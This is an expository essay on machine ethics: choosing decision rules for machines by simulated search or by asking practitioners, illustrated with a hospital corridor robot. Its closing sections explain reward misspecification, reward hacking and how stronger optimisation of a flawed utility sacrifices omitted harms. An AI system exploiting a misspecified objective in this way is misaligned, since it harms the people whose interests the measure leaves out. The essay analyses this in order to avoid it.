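# Fast ethical rules for machines: finding them by simulated trial or asking experienced people

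## Why a machine would follow rules instead of calculating

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines that behave acceptably towards the people they affect. Much of it concerns machines that have very little time to decide, such as a car with a pedestrian ahead of it, a program that ranks patients in a crowded emergency department, or a robot that carries supplies through hospital corridors. Such a machine could predict the consequences of every available act and choose the best one, or it could follow decision rules. A decision rule, which psychologists call a heuristic, is a short instruction for choosing an action based on a few observed features, without computing all the consequences. For example, the hospital robot might follow the rule "if someone is pushing a bed towards you, stop at the wall until the bed has passed".

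Engineers have two main ways to find such rules. They can test many candidates in simulation and keep those that do best by a stated measure, or they can ask people with long experience of the task what rules they follow. Both methods take work that would be unnecessary if the machine could calculate what to do instead. The argument that it usually cannot rests on a distinction from moral philosophy and on results from the theory of computation.

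### The standard and the procedure

A standard of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose an act. The two are easy to confuse, especially in consequentialism, the family of theories on which only outcomes matter morally. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) states the consequentialist standard that an act is right if and only if no alternative has better consequences. This standard doesn't require the agent to calculate those consequences. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, begins with the old objection that consequentialism defeats itself when a person tries to apply it. Many consequentialists reply that their theory recommends deciding in whatever way leads to the best outcome. Ord points out that, on this view, a consequentialist may have to give up calculating altogether.

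Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, commonly measures outcomes by well-being. According to act utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, while according to rule utilitarianism, it is the one that follows a rule that would produce the most well-being if generally followed. The theories conflict when breaking such a rule would produce more well-being in a particular case. Suppose the hospital robot is carrying blood for an urgent transfusion and the oncoming bed is empty. If stopping for every bed is the best rule overall, a rule utilitarian holds that the robot should stop, while an act utilitarian holds that it should drive on.

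Builders can give a machine rules without accepting rule utilitarianism. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that even a superintelligent robot could not compute all the consequences of its acts, so any sufficiently intelligent consequentialist agent will set up simple rules without changing its standard of rightness. The essay also objects to rule consequentialism as a standard. If the best rule is the one that has the best consequences when an agent follows it, that rule is just act consequentialism. If the rules are chosen for some other reason, such as being easy to compute, an agent that treats them as final will sometimes do worse than it could have. Neither objection applies to rules used only as a tool.

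The philosopher R. M. Hare made this into a theory of moral thinking with two levels. On the everyday level, which he called intuitive, people follow rules simple enough to remember and quick enough to use. On the critical level, they think through consequences to select those rules and occasionally to overrule them. Hare imagined two extremes: an "archangel", whose superhuman knowledge and powers of thought let it survey the results of every possible act on the spot without needing rules, and a "prole", who cannot think critically and always needs them. Real people are a mix of both. David McNaughton objected that nobody can keep the levels separate, reasoning as a utilitarian while acting as something else. Hare replied that he did his own moral thinking this way. One self-reported case is weak evidence about people, but the difficulty hardly arises for a machine, because its designers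 can do the critical thinking months ahead on large computers and install only the resulting rules.

The philosopher W. A. Bauer has proposed a machine based on Hare's two-level plan, with a set of established moral rules and a utility calculator. He offered it as an alternative to Don Howard and Ioan Muntean's design for a machine modelled on virtue, and he argues that it captures the most important features of theirs and has further benefits. Brad Hooker had objected to settling conflicts between rules by direct calculation, partly because people would lose confidence in the rules. Bauer replies that a machine has no confidence to lose, which is true, but the people who have to predict what it will do might.

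### What calculating costs

Even if a machine already knows what every act leads to, it still has to find the best plan. A plan can use one or more of the possible acts, each at most once, and their order matters because sounding a warning before moving is different from sounding it afterwards. Four possible acts give 64 plans, ten give 9,864,100, and twelve give more than 1.3 billion. Going from ten acts to eleven multiplies the count by eleven, so a computer ten times as fast would still need longer to check every plan for eleven acts than the original computer needed for ten.

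The number of people affected adds to the bill. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe a moral situation as a graph, with a node for each person or thing that matters and a link wherever one affects another. The breadth b of the machine's model is the number of nodes plus the number of links. Its depth H is the number of steps ahead that the machine works out. The cost of reasoning is then proportional to

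H × b × C,

where C is the number of candidate courses of action that the machine has to evaluate. Take a ward with 20 people and 40 links between them, so that b is 60, and look ten steps ahead. One plan costs on the order of 600 updates, and the 9,864,100 plans together cost about 5.9 billion.

A machine can reduce this calculation by lumping people together or looking less far ahead, but it will make mistakes as a result. Kanwal and colleagues call the expected loss, measured against an ideal agent without limits, "moral regret". They also treat ethical theories as locally efficient strategies, each suited to a different kind of demand. Their framework consists mainly of definitions, and one can accept the trade-off without accepting that duties are only a way to save effort. Moral regret is still useful because it gives meaning to the claim that one quick rule is better than another.

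Real machines do not know what their acts will lead to, so they have to infer it. Exact inference in an unrestricted network of causes and effects is NP-hard. Computer scientists call such problems intractable because they do not expect any algorithm to solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Approximate inference with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard in general. These results concern the worst case. Small problems stay easy, and a network with few connections may be quick to solve, so a robot may still be able to calculate in a particular corridor. But the results give designers a reason not to rely on calculation as the situations grow.

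### Whether duties are cheaper

When outcomes take a lot of computation to predict, a machine may save work by following duties instead, though published results on this conflict. Deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by duties and rules, seems to require no forecast.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) analyses how hard it is to decide whether a finished plan, a sequence of n acts, is permissible under various principles. Its model includes a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes and to individual acts, with higher numbers meaning better. Under the paper's duty principle, a plan is permissible if no act in it has a number below zero. The machine only has to look up n numbers, so the time needed grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

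The utilitarian check is far harder. A plan passes only if the agent could not have reached a state with a higher total value than the one in which the plan ends. Lindner and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the input's size. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof adds two buttons to an arbitrary planning puzzle. Each button is worth one point, and nothing else has any value. The first button always works, but the second works only once the puzzle is solved. The plan "press the first button" scores one point, so it is impermissible exactly when the agent could score two, that is, when the puzzle has a solution. A method that judged such plans quickly could therefore solve every planning puzzle quickly.

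Some principles that sound like simple rules also take a lot of computation to check. In the same model, a plan violates "do no harm" if it ends in a harm that would have been absent had the agent skipped some of the steps. To rule out a violation, a checker may have to consider every way of leaving steps out, and a plan of 20 steps has 1,048,576 of them. This problem is co-NP-complete, which means that a violation is quick to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which also forbids a robot to let avoidable harm happen, is as hard to check as utilitarianism. Unlike "stop for beds", "do no harm" requires the machine to trace consequences, so a written principle need not be a decision rule in the sense used here.

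Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that consequentialism and deontology are in equivalent complexity classes and that only hedonism takes less computation. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report his result as exponential time in the worst case for both consequentialism and deontology, and say it conflicts with the finding that duties take linear time.

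The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Reynolds stated a condition that an act must satisfy under each ethical position and analysed the time it takes to meet that condition. Lindner and colleagues start with a moral value already assigned to every act. In their version of the footbridge dilemma, where pushing one man to his death would stop a runaway trolley and save five, the push has the value −1 because the modellers entered −1. The running time does not include the work of deciding on that value. Looking up a verdict that somebody has already reached takes little computation, but this saving tends to vanish when a machine has to derive its duties by logic. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) surveys results on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and on related systems, and concludes that moral reasoning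 in them is generally intractable. It adds that intractable logics can still be useful in practice, for instance to verify the behaviour of programs.

A toy experiment by Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much a machine can save by storing rules. They built ten situations, each with several possible acts whose consequences had random values between −40 and +40, unknown to the program at the start. One algorithm tried every act, then compared all the recorded values again each time a situation came up. A second also tried every act, but then stored the best one as a rule of the form "in this situation, do that". Over 300 decisions, both settled on the best available values, but the second used one twentieth of the resources. A third algorithm took the first act with a positive value. It was also much faster than the first algorithm, but its results were only satisfactory.

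The stored rules could hardly fail here, because the same ten situations kept recurring with the same values. Situations in a hospital corridor never repeat exactly, so a useful rule has to cover cases that nobody has tried. Stenseke and Balkenius themselves suggest that in a car with specialised sensors and extensive training, the time spent on the ethical choice may be trivial compared with everything else. Where that is so, speed alone is a weak reason for using rules. The work has moved into the training, however, and somebody still has to decide what the training should produce.

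### Where the rules come from

Bauer's machine follows "established" moral rules. He mentions only in passing that neural networks might help to find new ones, and leaves that to software engineers. Very few rules are established for hospital robots, and no moral tradition covers, for example, how long a supply robot should wait for a bed.

One way to find rules is rule search. The designers write a utility function, perhaps one that counts minutes of delay to patients and weighs collisions heavily, and a simulator, a program that plays out what happens when an agent follows a given rule. A search program then generates candidate rules, scores each one in the simulator by the utility function, and keeps the best. The other way is elicitation, which means asking people for rules or for judgments from which rules can be inferred. These people may be practitioners with long experience of the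 task, such as porters and nurses, or ethicists trained in moral theory.

Search and elicitation do not match the categories that machine ethics already uses. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey covering 48 ethical machines, credits those categories to Allen and colleagues, who in 2005 distinguished top-down approaches, which are driven by a theory, from bottom-up approaches, which learn, and from hybrids of the two. A searched rule is learned, since it is selected by trial and nobody wrote it, but the utility function that decides the trials is fixed in advance, which is top-down. Elicited rules can fall on either side. If a senior nurse states a rule and a programmer enters it unchanged, the approach looks top-down, although the rule grew out of practice. A learning program may instead infer the rule from the nurse's judgments of a few hundred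 cases, which is bottom-up.

A more telling difference is that a search keeps facts and values separate, while elicitation mixes them. In a search, the simulator supplies the facts about consequences and the utility function supplies the values, so a critic can inspect either one alone. A porter who says "always stop for beds" is reporting both what tends to happen in corridors and whose delay matters more, and may not be able to tell the designers how much of the rule comes from each.

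## How a search over candidate rules works

Before a rule search can start, its designers have to supply a simulator, a utility function and a candidate set, which contains every rule that the search is able to consider. The task then has an exact statement. Let R be the candidate set, and let D describe the cases that the machine will meet, including how often each kind occurs. Let U(r, s) be the utility of everything that follows when the machine obeys rule r in case s. The search is for the rule

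r* = argmax E[U(r, s)],

where r ranges over R, s is a random case from D, and E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. In words, r* is the candidate that does best on average in the cases the machine will meet.

Nobody can average over every case that a hospital robot might ever meet. The search program therefore simulates n cases and uses the mean score,

(1/n) × [U(r, s₁) + U(r, s₂) + … + U(r, sₙ)],

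as an estimate. Most of the method's failures come from the gap between this mean and the true average, or from simulated cases that do not resemble D.

### From a candidate set to a tested rule

Designers usually define the candidate set with a small grammar instead of a list, and the search can find only rules that the grammar can express. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a grammar for clinical rules. Its smallest pieces are tests of a single feature, such as "age is at least 65" or "systolic blood pressure is below 90". "And", "or" and "not" join these tests into conditions. The conditions then go into a branching program, which takes each patient down one path of yes-or-no questions, or into a scoring program, which adds up points and compares the total with a threshold.

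Xu and colleagues score their rules on patient records and need no simulator, because each record already contains the right answer. A robot's choices change what happens next, so its designers need to know the consequences of acts that nobody took. Engineers can write a simulator by hand or train one. *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (2020) trains a statistical model to predict outcomes from an organisation's records of past decisions and their results, then searches for the decision strategy with the best predicted outcomes. The records cover only what people actually did, so the model's prediction is a guess for anything they never tried, such as a porter leaving a robot running beside a resuscitation team.

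The search takes the utility function as given, so a harm that is missing from U is missing from every score.

Next, the program plays out each rule in n cases. Most simulators use random numbers, for example to decide who comes round the corner. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) recommends choosing those numbers in advance and reusing them for every candidate, so that all the rules face the same scenarios. Otherwise one rule might face an emergency that another doesn't, and the difference in their scores would be partly luck.

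The program then picks the rule with the highest mean and retests it on new cases. This step is now routine in automated heuristic design, where language models write short programs for optimisation puzzles. *PathWise* (2026) uses only the training cases until the search budget runs out, then runs only the final program on the test cases. *EPOCH* (2026) does the same when searching for programs that find short round trips through a set of cities. It trains on 64 maps of 50 cities and tests on 300 new maps at each of four sizes, from 20 cities to 200.

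### An invented example

In this invented example, a hospital robot meets 1,000 people in a corridor, of whom 900 walk unaided, 99 use a walking aid, and one is lying on the floor. The robot loses 1 point each time it stops. It loses 50 points for driving past someone with a walking aid, who may stumble, and 10,000 for driving past the person on the floor, because it could have raised the alarm. It loses nothing for driving past someone walking unaided.

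| Rule | 900 walkers | 99 with aids | 1 on the floor | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | −4,950 | −10,000 | −14.95 |
| Always stop | −900 | −99 | −1 | −1.00 |
| Stop for aids | 0 | −99 | −10,000 | −10.10 |
| Stop only for the floor | 0 | −4,950 | −1 | −4.95 |
| Stop for aids or the floor | 0 | −99 | −1 | −0.10 |

The last rule does much better than the others in the table. A rule chooses one of two acts for each of three kinds of people, so there are eight possible rules. The three not in the table stop for walkers but drive past somebody who needs more care, and they all do worse than always stopping.

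In this toy case, "stop for aids" scores ten times worse than "always stop", even though it sounds considerate and a designer might well have written it down first. Nearly all of the loss comes from one person in a thousand.

### Ways to search

Scoring every candidate, or enumeration, works well for eight rules but soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. If the robot observes k yes-or-no features, it can distinguish 2^k situations, and there are 2^(2^k) ways to assign "stop" or "go" to them. Three features give 256 rules, and five give about 4.3 billion. With that many rules, designers have to restrict the candidate set or search it without scoring every rule.

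One restriction is to allow only small decision trees, which ask a few questions in sequence and then choose an act. The best small tree can be found by dynamic programming, a technique that splits a problem into smaller ones and stores their solutions for reuse. *Optimal Decision Trees for Nonlinear Metrics* (2020) describes the step for trees that sort cases into classes: try every feature as the first question, find the best subtree for each answer, and add up their errors. With costs in place of errors, the lowest cost for a group S using at most d questions in a row is

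C(S, d) = min over f of [C(S with f, d − 1) + C(S without f, d − 1)],

where f is a feature and C(S, 0) is the cost of the best single act for everyone in S. The program never solves the same subgroup twice. *Learning stochastic decision trees* (2021) proves that a plain recursive search of this kind returns a tree with the fewest errors on the sample for a given depth.

The corridor example shows why the search should cover whole trees. Suppose the robot can ask two questions, "Is the person on the floor?" and "Does the person have a walking aid?" With no questions, the best act is to stop for everyone, at a total penalty of 1,000. Asking only about the floor doesn't help, because the robot stops for the person on the floor at a penalty of 1, and its best act for the other 999 people is still to stop. Asking only about aids doesn't help either, since the 901 people without aids include the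 one on the floor. A common shortcut builds trees one question at a time and ends when no question lowers the total, so it would return "always stop". The recursion tries both questions together and finds the tree with a total penalty of 100.

Finding the best decision tree is tractable only for small trees. *Proper decision trees* (2025) cites Hyafil and Rivest's 1976 proof that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete. Even so, *MurTree* (Demirović and Lukina, 2020) handles data sets with tens of thousands of cases by limiting the tree's depth and number of questions. The recursion also needs the cost of each act in each case, and the total cost must be the sum of these. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) works out which other objectives dynamic programming can handle. If stopping for one person changes whom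 the robot meets next, a single stop no longer has a well-defined cost, and the designers have to simulate the whole trip.

Genetic search can handle sequences of decisions. *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990) describes SAMUEL, a program that used genetic search to find rules for a plane evading a missile. The plane's six sensors could produce over 25 million combinations of readings, and the plane could turn at nine rates. Each candidate was a plan of up to 32 if-then rules. A plan scored 1,000 points in an episode if the plane escaped, and between 10 and 200 if the missile hit it, depending on how long the plane had survived.

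SAMUEL kept a population of 100 plans and tested each one in 20 simulated flights per round, or about 400,000 flights over 200 rounds. It copied the better plans more often. It also made new plans by exchanging rules between two existing plans and by randomly changing a number in a rule, such as the distance at which to turn. Every ten rounds, Grefenstette and colleagues retested the best fifth of the plans in 100 new flights, and the winner went to the final test. When they switched off the exchange of rules, the plans were significantly worse throughout.

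### Language models as editors of rules

Random changes rarely improve a rule, so in the newest kind of search a language model reads a rule written as computer code, along with its results, and proposes an edited version. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, tried this with GPT-4o, by then an old model, on a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. They scored each rule by its mean reward over ten landing attempts. After about 200 calls to the model, the search produced a 59-line program that anyone who reads code can follow. Near the ground, for instance, it fires the main engine whenever the craft is falling faster than a set speed. An engineer who thinks that speed is wrong can change it without retraining anything.

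The information given to the model mattered a great deal. With about 45 calls, a method that also told the model how failures had happened reached a mean reward of 66.6, while two methods without that information reached 9.1 and 6.2. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) uses the same idea, giving the model both a policy's scores and traces of its behaviour.

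Guo and colleagues emphasise that their program landed successfully in 70% of episodes, against 60% for a neural network trained on a similar number of simulated steps. This is weak evidence for the program, because their search maximised mean reward, and the network earned a higher mean reward (214 against 143.6). If the 70% comes from ten episodes, the program's lead is also only one landing, and they report no retest on new episodes. The experiment does show that a language model can find a short, readable policy that performs in the same range as an opaque one.

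Xu and colleagues similarly use a language model to draft a clinical rule from a statistical summary of the data and the model's own medical knowledge, then make small edits in response to errors. The program keeps every valid version, so an auditor can trace how the rule developed. In tests on medical data sets, the rules predicted about as well as leading methods, with the clearest advantage where data were scarce or one outcome was very rare. However, the model's medical knowledge comes from what people have written, so this kind of search includes some expert opinion from the start.

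Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, already treated intelligibility to the user as an aim of machine learning, in addition to accuracy and speed. Genetic search often fails to produce readable rules. *EvoSpeak* (2025) gives an example of an evolved scheduling rule that divides one sum by another and includes an exponential and a logarithm. It proposes that a language model explain such formulas in plain words. The machine would still run the formula, so a manager who approves the explanation has not checked the rule itself.

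### Rare cases

Suppose the designers of the corridor robot simulate 200 people. The chance that none of them is on the floor is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If nobody is, "stop for aids" and "stop for aids or the floor" produce the same behaviour and tie for best, with a score of about −0.10. If the search breaks ties in favour of the shorter rule, which is normally sensible, it selects "stop for aids". The true mean score of that rule is −10.10, which is about a hundred times worse than its simulated score and ten times worse than stopping for everyone.

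If one of the 200 cases has a person on the floor, that case alone lowers the average score of "stop for aids" by 50 points. The rule's measured score is therefore about −0.10 if no such case appears and about −50 or worse if any do, and it is never close to the true score.

A retest of the same size helps little, since it also has an 82% chance of including nobody on the floor. There is a 67% chance that the search and the retest both miss the case. The designers would have to simulate 2,995 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one who is on the floor. For a hazard that affects one person in a million, they would have to simulate about three million.

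Designers need far fewer simulated people if they include the rare case on purpose. They can simulate 100 people of each kind and weight the three averages by 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. In this example, 300 simulated people are then enough to give every rule its exact score. But somebody has to know that people sometimes lie on corridor floors, and roughly how often, and a porter is more likely to know this than a programmer.

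Several recent systems try to automate the search for difficult cases. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) shows the language model examples on which its current program does badly and explains why. The resulting programs performed about 28 times better in the worst case than those of FunSearch, an earlier method, and also did better on average. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a language model evolves cases that are hard for one rule and easy for another. MOSAIC discards a rule that loses even on cases designed to favour it. If each rule wins on some cases, a decision tree learns which to use when. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets up a game in which one side evolves programs and the other evolves cases to defeat them. The programs generalised substantially better to unfamiliar cases than programs from the same kind of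 search on a fixed set of cases.

These methods can only produce cases that the simulator can represent. If nobody wrote "lying on the floor" into the corridor program, no adversary will find it. The methods also test performance on the hardest cases, while the formula uses the average over D. The rule that does best on the hardest cases may not have the best average, and whether to prefer it is a question about values.

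### The winner's inflated score

Even with a perfect simulator, the winning rule's score is too high on average. Each mean score is a rule's true value plus a random sampling error, and picking the highest score favours rules whose errors happen to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options have equal value and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.85 on average. The excess shrinks to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. These last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their own table, which originally gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

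More candidates make it worse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected excess for the best of K candidates as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, and κ is the average of the highest of K random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If 16 rules are equally good (h² = 0) and σ is 2 points, the winner will look about 3.5 points better than it is. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that each generation is scored on new cases. Rare disasters like the person on the floor violate the first assumption, and most real searches violate the second by scoring every generation on the same cases.

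Hu and Tang had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by topic and solving school maths problems. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. These instructions are not ethical rules, but the search follows the same loop described above. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the proposals were real improvements. When the program used 16 items to choose between instructions, the final instruction's score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 unseen items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

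A search may pick the best rule even when luck has inflated that rule's score. Hu and Tang tried several stricter tests for accepting a change, but over whole runs none did better than keeping whichever version scored higher. Larger selection sets led to better instructions on the question-sorting task but not on the maths task. The more consistent danger is that people will believe the inflated score. Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 items that the search had never used removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The same items can serve for only one such check, because if the designers dislike the result and resume searching, those items have influenced the search.

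### Overfitting and the size of the candidate set

Overfitting means that a rule fits coincidences in the cases used to choose it, which do not recur elsewhere. Suppose the designers simulate 2,995 people in the corridor, and the only three on the floor all happen to be near the lift. "Stop for aids or for anyone on the floor near the lift" then ties with the best rule. If the search picks it, the robot will drive past someone who has fallen by the window. The search could not make this mistake if none of the candidate rules mentioned location.

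Ng and Jordan turn this point into a theorem about how many scenarios a machine with two possible acts needs before the scores of all the candidate rules are close to their true values at once. The number depends on the variety of the candidate set, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a rule for every possible combination of acts. The eight corridor rules have a VC dimension of three. The required number of scenarios grows as a polynomial in this dimension and doesn't depend on how complicated the simulated world is, so a short list of rules can be tested even in a very complicated hospital. But the number also grows with the largest possible gain or loss relative to the error that the designers will tolerate, so a possible loss of 10,000 points requires many scenarios even when the list is short.

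In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a related argument for simple rules. He recalls that Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of calculating the best mix of investments, but divided his own retirement money equally among the options. Studies found that equal division beat the calculation by several financial criteria, even when the calculation used ten years of stock data. With 50 options, the calculation would need about 500 years of data to come out ahead, because it relies on many quantities that are estimated inaccurately from a limited sample, while equal division requires no estimates. A small set of candidate rules can likewise lead to a better choice than a large one, even when the large set contains better rules.

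Simple rules have less of an advantage in simulation than on the stock market, because simulated cases are quick to generate. Designers can often produce the equivalent of 500 years of data overnight, which gives them a very precise estimate of how each rule performs in the simulator.

### When the simulator differs from the world

Grefenstette and colleagues measured the effect of such a difference by training SAMUEL on one version of their flight simulator and testing it on another. In the fixed version, the missile always started 1,000 units away at the same speed, aimed straight at the plane. In the variable version, distance, speed and aim changed by up to 20% from one episode to the next. Plans learned in the fixed version did well there but much worse in the variable one, and their success fell steadily as the starting conditions varied more. This is probably because a fixed start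 rewards plans that rely on timing, such as "wait three steps and turn hard right", which works if the missile always arrives at the same moment.

Plans from the variable version took longer to learn but did well in both versions. The same pattern appeared when the researchers added large random errors to the sensor readings. Plans trained with perfect sensors failed with noisy ones, while plans trained with noisy sensors did just as well when the noise was removed. Grefenstette and colleagues conclude that a simulator that cannot match the world should be less regular than the world. A corridor simulator should therefore vary lighting, walking speeds and crowding beyond what the hospital has recorded. This extra variation protects against regularities found only in the simulator, but it cannot add kinds of events that the simulator leaves out.

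Most machine ethics research has used much cruder simulators than this one. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed studies in which agents learn ethical behaviour by trial and error from rewards. Many of the test worlds were grids with forbidden squares, and in two papers the agent learned to play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts. They found only two moderately sophisticated simulations, one of electricity grids and one of financial markets. Research teams rarely used the same test, and they usually compared their agent with one that had no ethics. High scores in such simulations are weak evidence that an agent would behave ethically in a hospital.

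### Rules and their environments

Gigerenzer holds that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to the environment in which someone uses it. His best-known moral example is organ donation. Most people seem to follow the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it". In France and Austria, where everybody is a donor unless they opt out, this rule made 99.9% of citizens potential donors. In Germany, where people have to opt in, the same rule led to a figure of 12%.

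Which of the corridor robot's rules is more ethical depends on where the robot is used, which the formula represents as D. "Always stop" beats "stop for aids" when one person in 1,000 is on the floor. If the figure were below about one in 11,000, with the share of walking aids unchanged, "stop for aids" would be better.

Gigerenzer distinguishes small worlds, where all the alternatives, consequences and probabilities are known, from large worlds, where surprises happen. He argues that maximising makes sense in a small world, but its results may not carry over to a large one. A simulator is a small world by construction, so evidence from real corridors is needed to show that the best rule the search finds in the simulator also suits them.

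Studies of programs found by search mostly support him. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) is about programs that solve logic puzzles. Rules found on one family of puzzles generally stayed competitive on new puzzles from that family, but only some carried over to other families. *EoH-S* (2025) argues that the rule with the best average in training often fails on cases of a different type or size, and proposes evolving a set of complementary rules instead. *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (2025) fits separate rules to separate classes of problem and applies the most suitable one to each new case. On unfamiliar classes, this improved on single-rule methods by 6.06% for packing items into bins and 0.98% for routing vehicles. A hospital could similarly give its robot one rule for the wards and another for the basement,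 if the robot can tell which area it is in.

### When every machine follows the rule

Each machine's environment includes the other machines, so installing a rule in all of them changes that environment. Suppose ten robots each choose between a short corridor and a detour. The detour always takes six minutes. The short corridor takes two minutes, plus one for every other robot in it. In a simulation with only one robot, "take the short corridor" is the better rule, at two minutes a trip. When all ten robots follow that rule, each trip takes 11 minutes. Sending three robots through the corridor and seven by the detour would cut the average to 5.4 minutes.

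Let V(r, q) be the mean utility of a robot that follows rule r while all the others follow rule q. An ordinary search holds q fixed and looks for the r with the highest V(r, q). Designers who intend to install the same rule in every robot need the r with the highest V(r, r), which can be a different rule.

Testing candidates against a variety of other agents partly solves this problem. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a language model writes programs for multi-player games, and a new program enters a pool only after winning more than 60% of its games against the programs already there. This filters out programs that can beat only one opponent. But a program can win most of its games even when the whole population would do better if everyone followed a different rule. To detect this, the simulator has to install each candidate in every machine at once, which also makes each trial require more computation.

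## The utility that the search serves

A rule search can work perfectly and still choose a bad rule, because it ranks rules only by its utility function. Suppose the designers of the corridor robot forget that people with walking aids may stumble, and set the penalty for driving past them to 0 instead of 50. "Stop for aids or the floor" still scores −0.10, because it stops 100 times per 1,000 people and loses a point each time. The search now picks "stop only for the floor", which stops once per 1,000 people and scores −0.001. With the stumbles counted, this rule scores −4.95, about 50 times worse than the rule it replaced and five times worse than stopping for everyone.

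A retest on new cases would not reveal the mistake, however many people the designers simulate, because the retest uses the same utility function.

### Omitted harms, wrong weights and proxies

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a substitute for the true objective misspecified when it ranks the results in a different order than the true objective would. Wrong numbers can therefore be harmless if they leave the order unchanged. For example, if the designers deducted 20 points instead of 50 for passing someone with a walking aid, the search would still pick the same rule. The order can change if the designers leave out a harm, give it the wrong weight, or measure something else in its place.

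Omissions from a utility function can be hard to notice. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest safety score for self-driving cars, a penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Under this score, a car that narrowly misses someone does as well as one that keeps its distance. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a chief executive who tells a very capable AI system to maximise profits. Most people given that instruction would still refuse to steal or kill, but the system would avoid such acts only if they lowered profits.

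A formula can also include a harm but give it far too little weight. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested published scoring formulas for self-driving cars by calculating how often a car would have to crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. Even under the most cautious formula, driving would still score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The paper rejects the defence that a lenient penalty encourages a learning program to gather experience on the road, because the true objective is part of the task and should not change with the driver's skill.

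A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the real aim. If the corridor robot loses points only when its bumper registers a contact, it loses none when a patient jumps aside and falls. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes this error from measuring the right thing in too few places. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. Adding something the score left out often introduces a proxy. To penalise near misses, driving researchers score the distance to the nearest vehicle or the time left before a collision, but these measures only approximate danger.

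### Why a stronger search does more damage

A weak search may never find the rule that exploits a faulty utility function. Suppose the program tests only some of the eight corridor rules, picked at random, and keeps the one that scores highest on the faulty function, which ignores walking aids. The table gives the average result over all possible picks.

| Rules tested | Score by the faulty function | True score |
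|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.50 | −7.98 |
| 2 | −2.51 | −5.34 |
| 4 | −0.36 | −3.61 |
| 6 | −0.05 | −3.94 |
| 8 | −0.001 | −4.95 |

The score that the designers see keeps improving as the search widens. The true score also improves at first, because the search discards rules that let the machine drive past the person on the floor, and both functions count that harm. Beyond four rules, the true score gets worse, because a wider search is more likely to include "stop only for the floor". This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

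Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about utility functions that omit attributes that matter. If the function increases with each attribute it includes, and optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The attributes compete for limited resources, so moving resources from omitted attributes to included ones increases utility. In the corridor, the robot protects people with walking aids by spending time on stops. If its utility function includes only time saved, the robot can increase its utility by cutting all of that stopping time.

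Wrong weights can do similar damage even when nothing is missing. Suppose two goods, a and b, share ten units of effort, and their true value is 2a + b, but the designers write a + 2b. An even split is truly worth 15. A perfect search on the faulty formula puts everything into b, which is worth only 10, so a weaker search that stopped at the even split would have done better. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant agent whose utility depends on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off between them, its best plan can be to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

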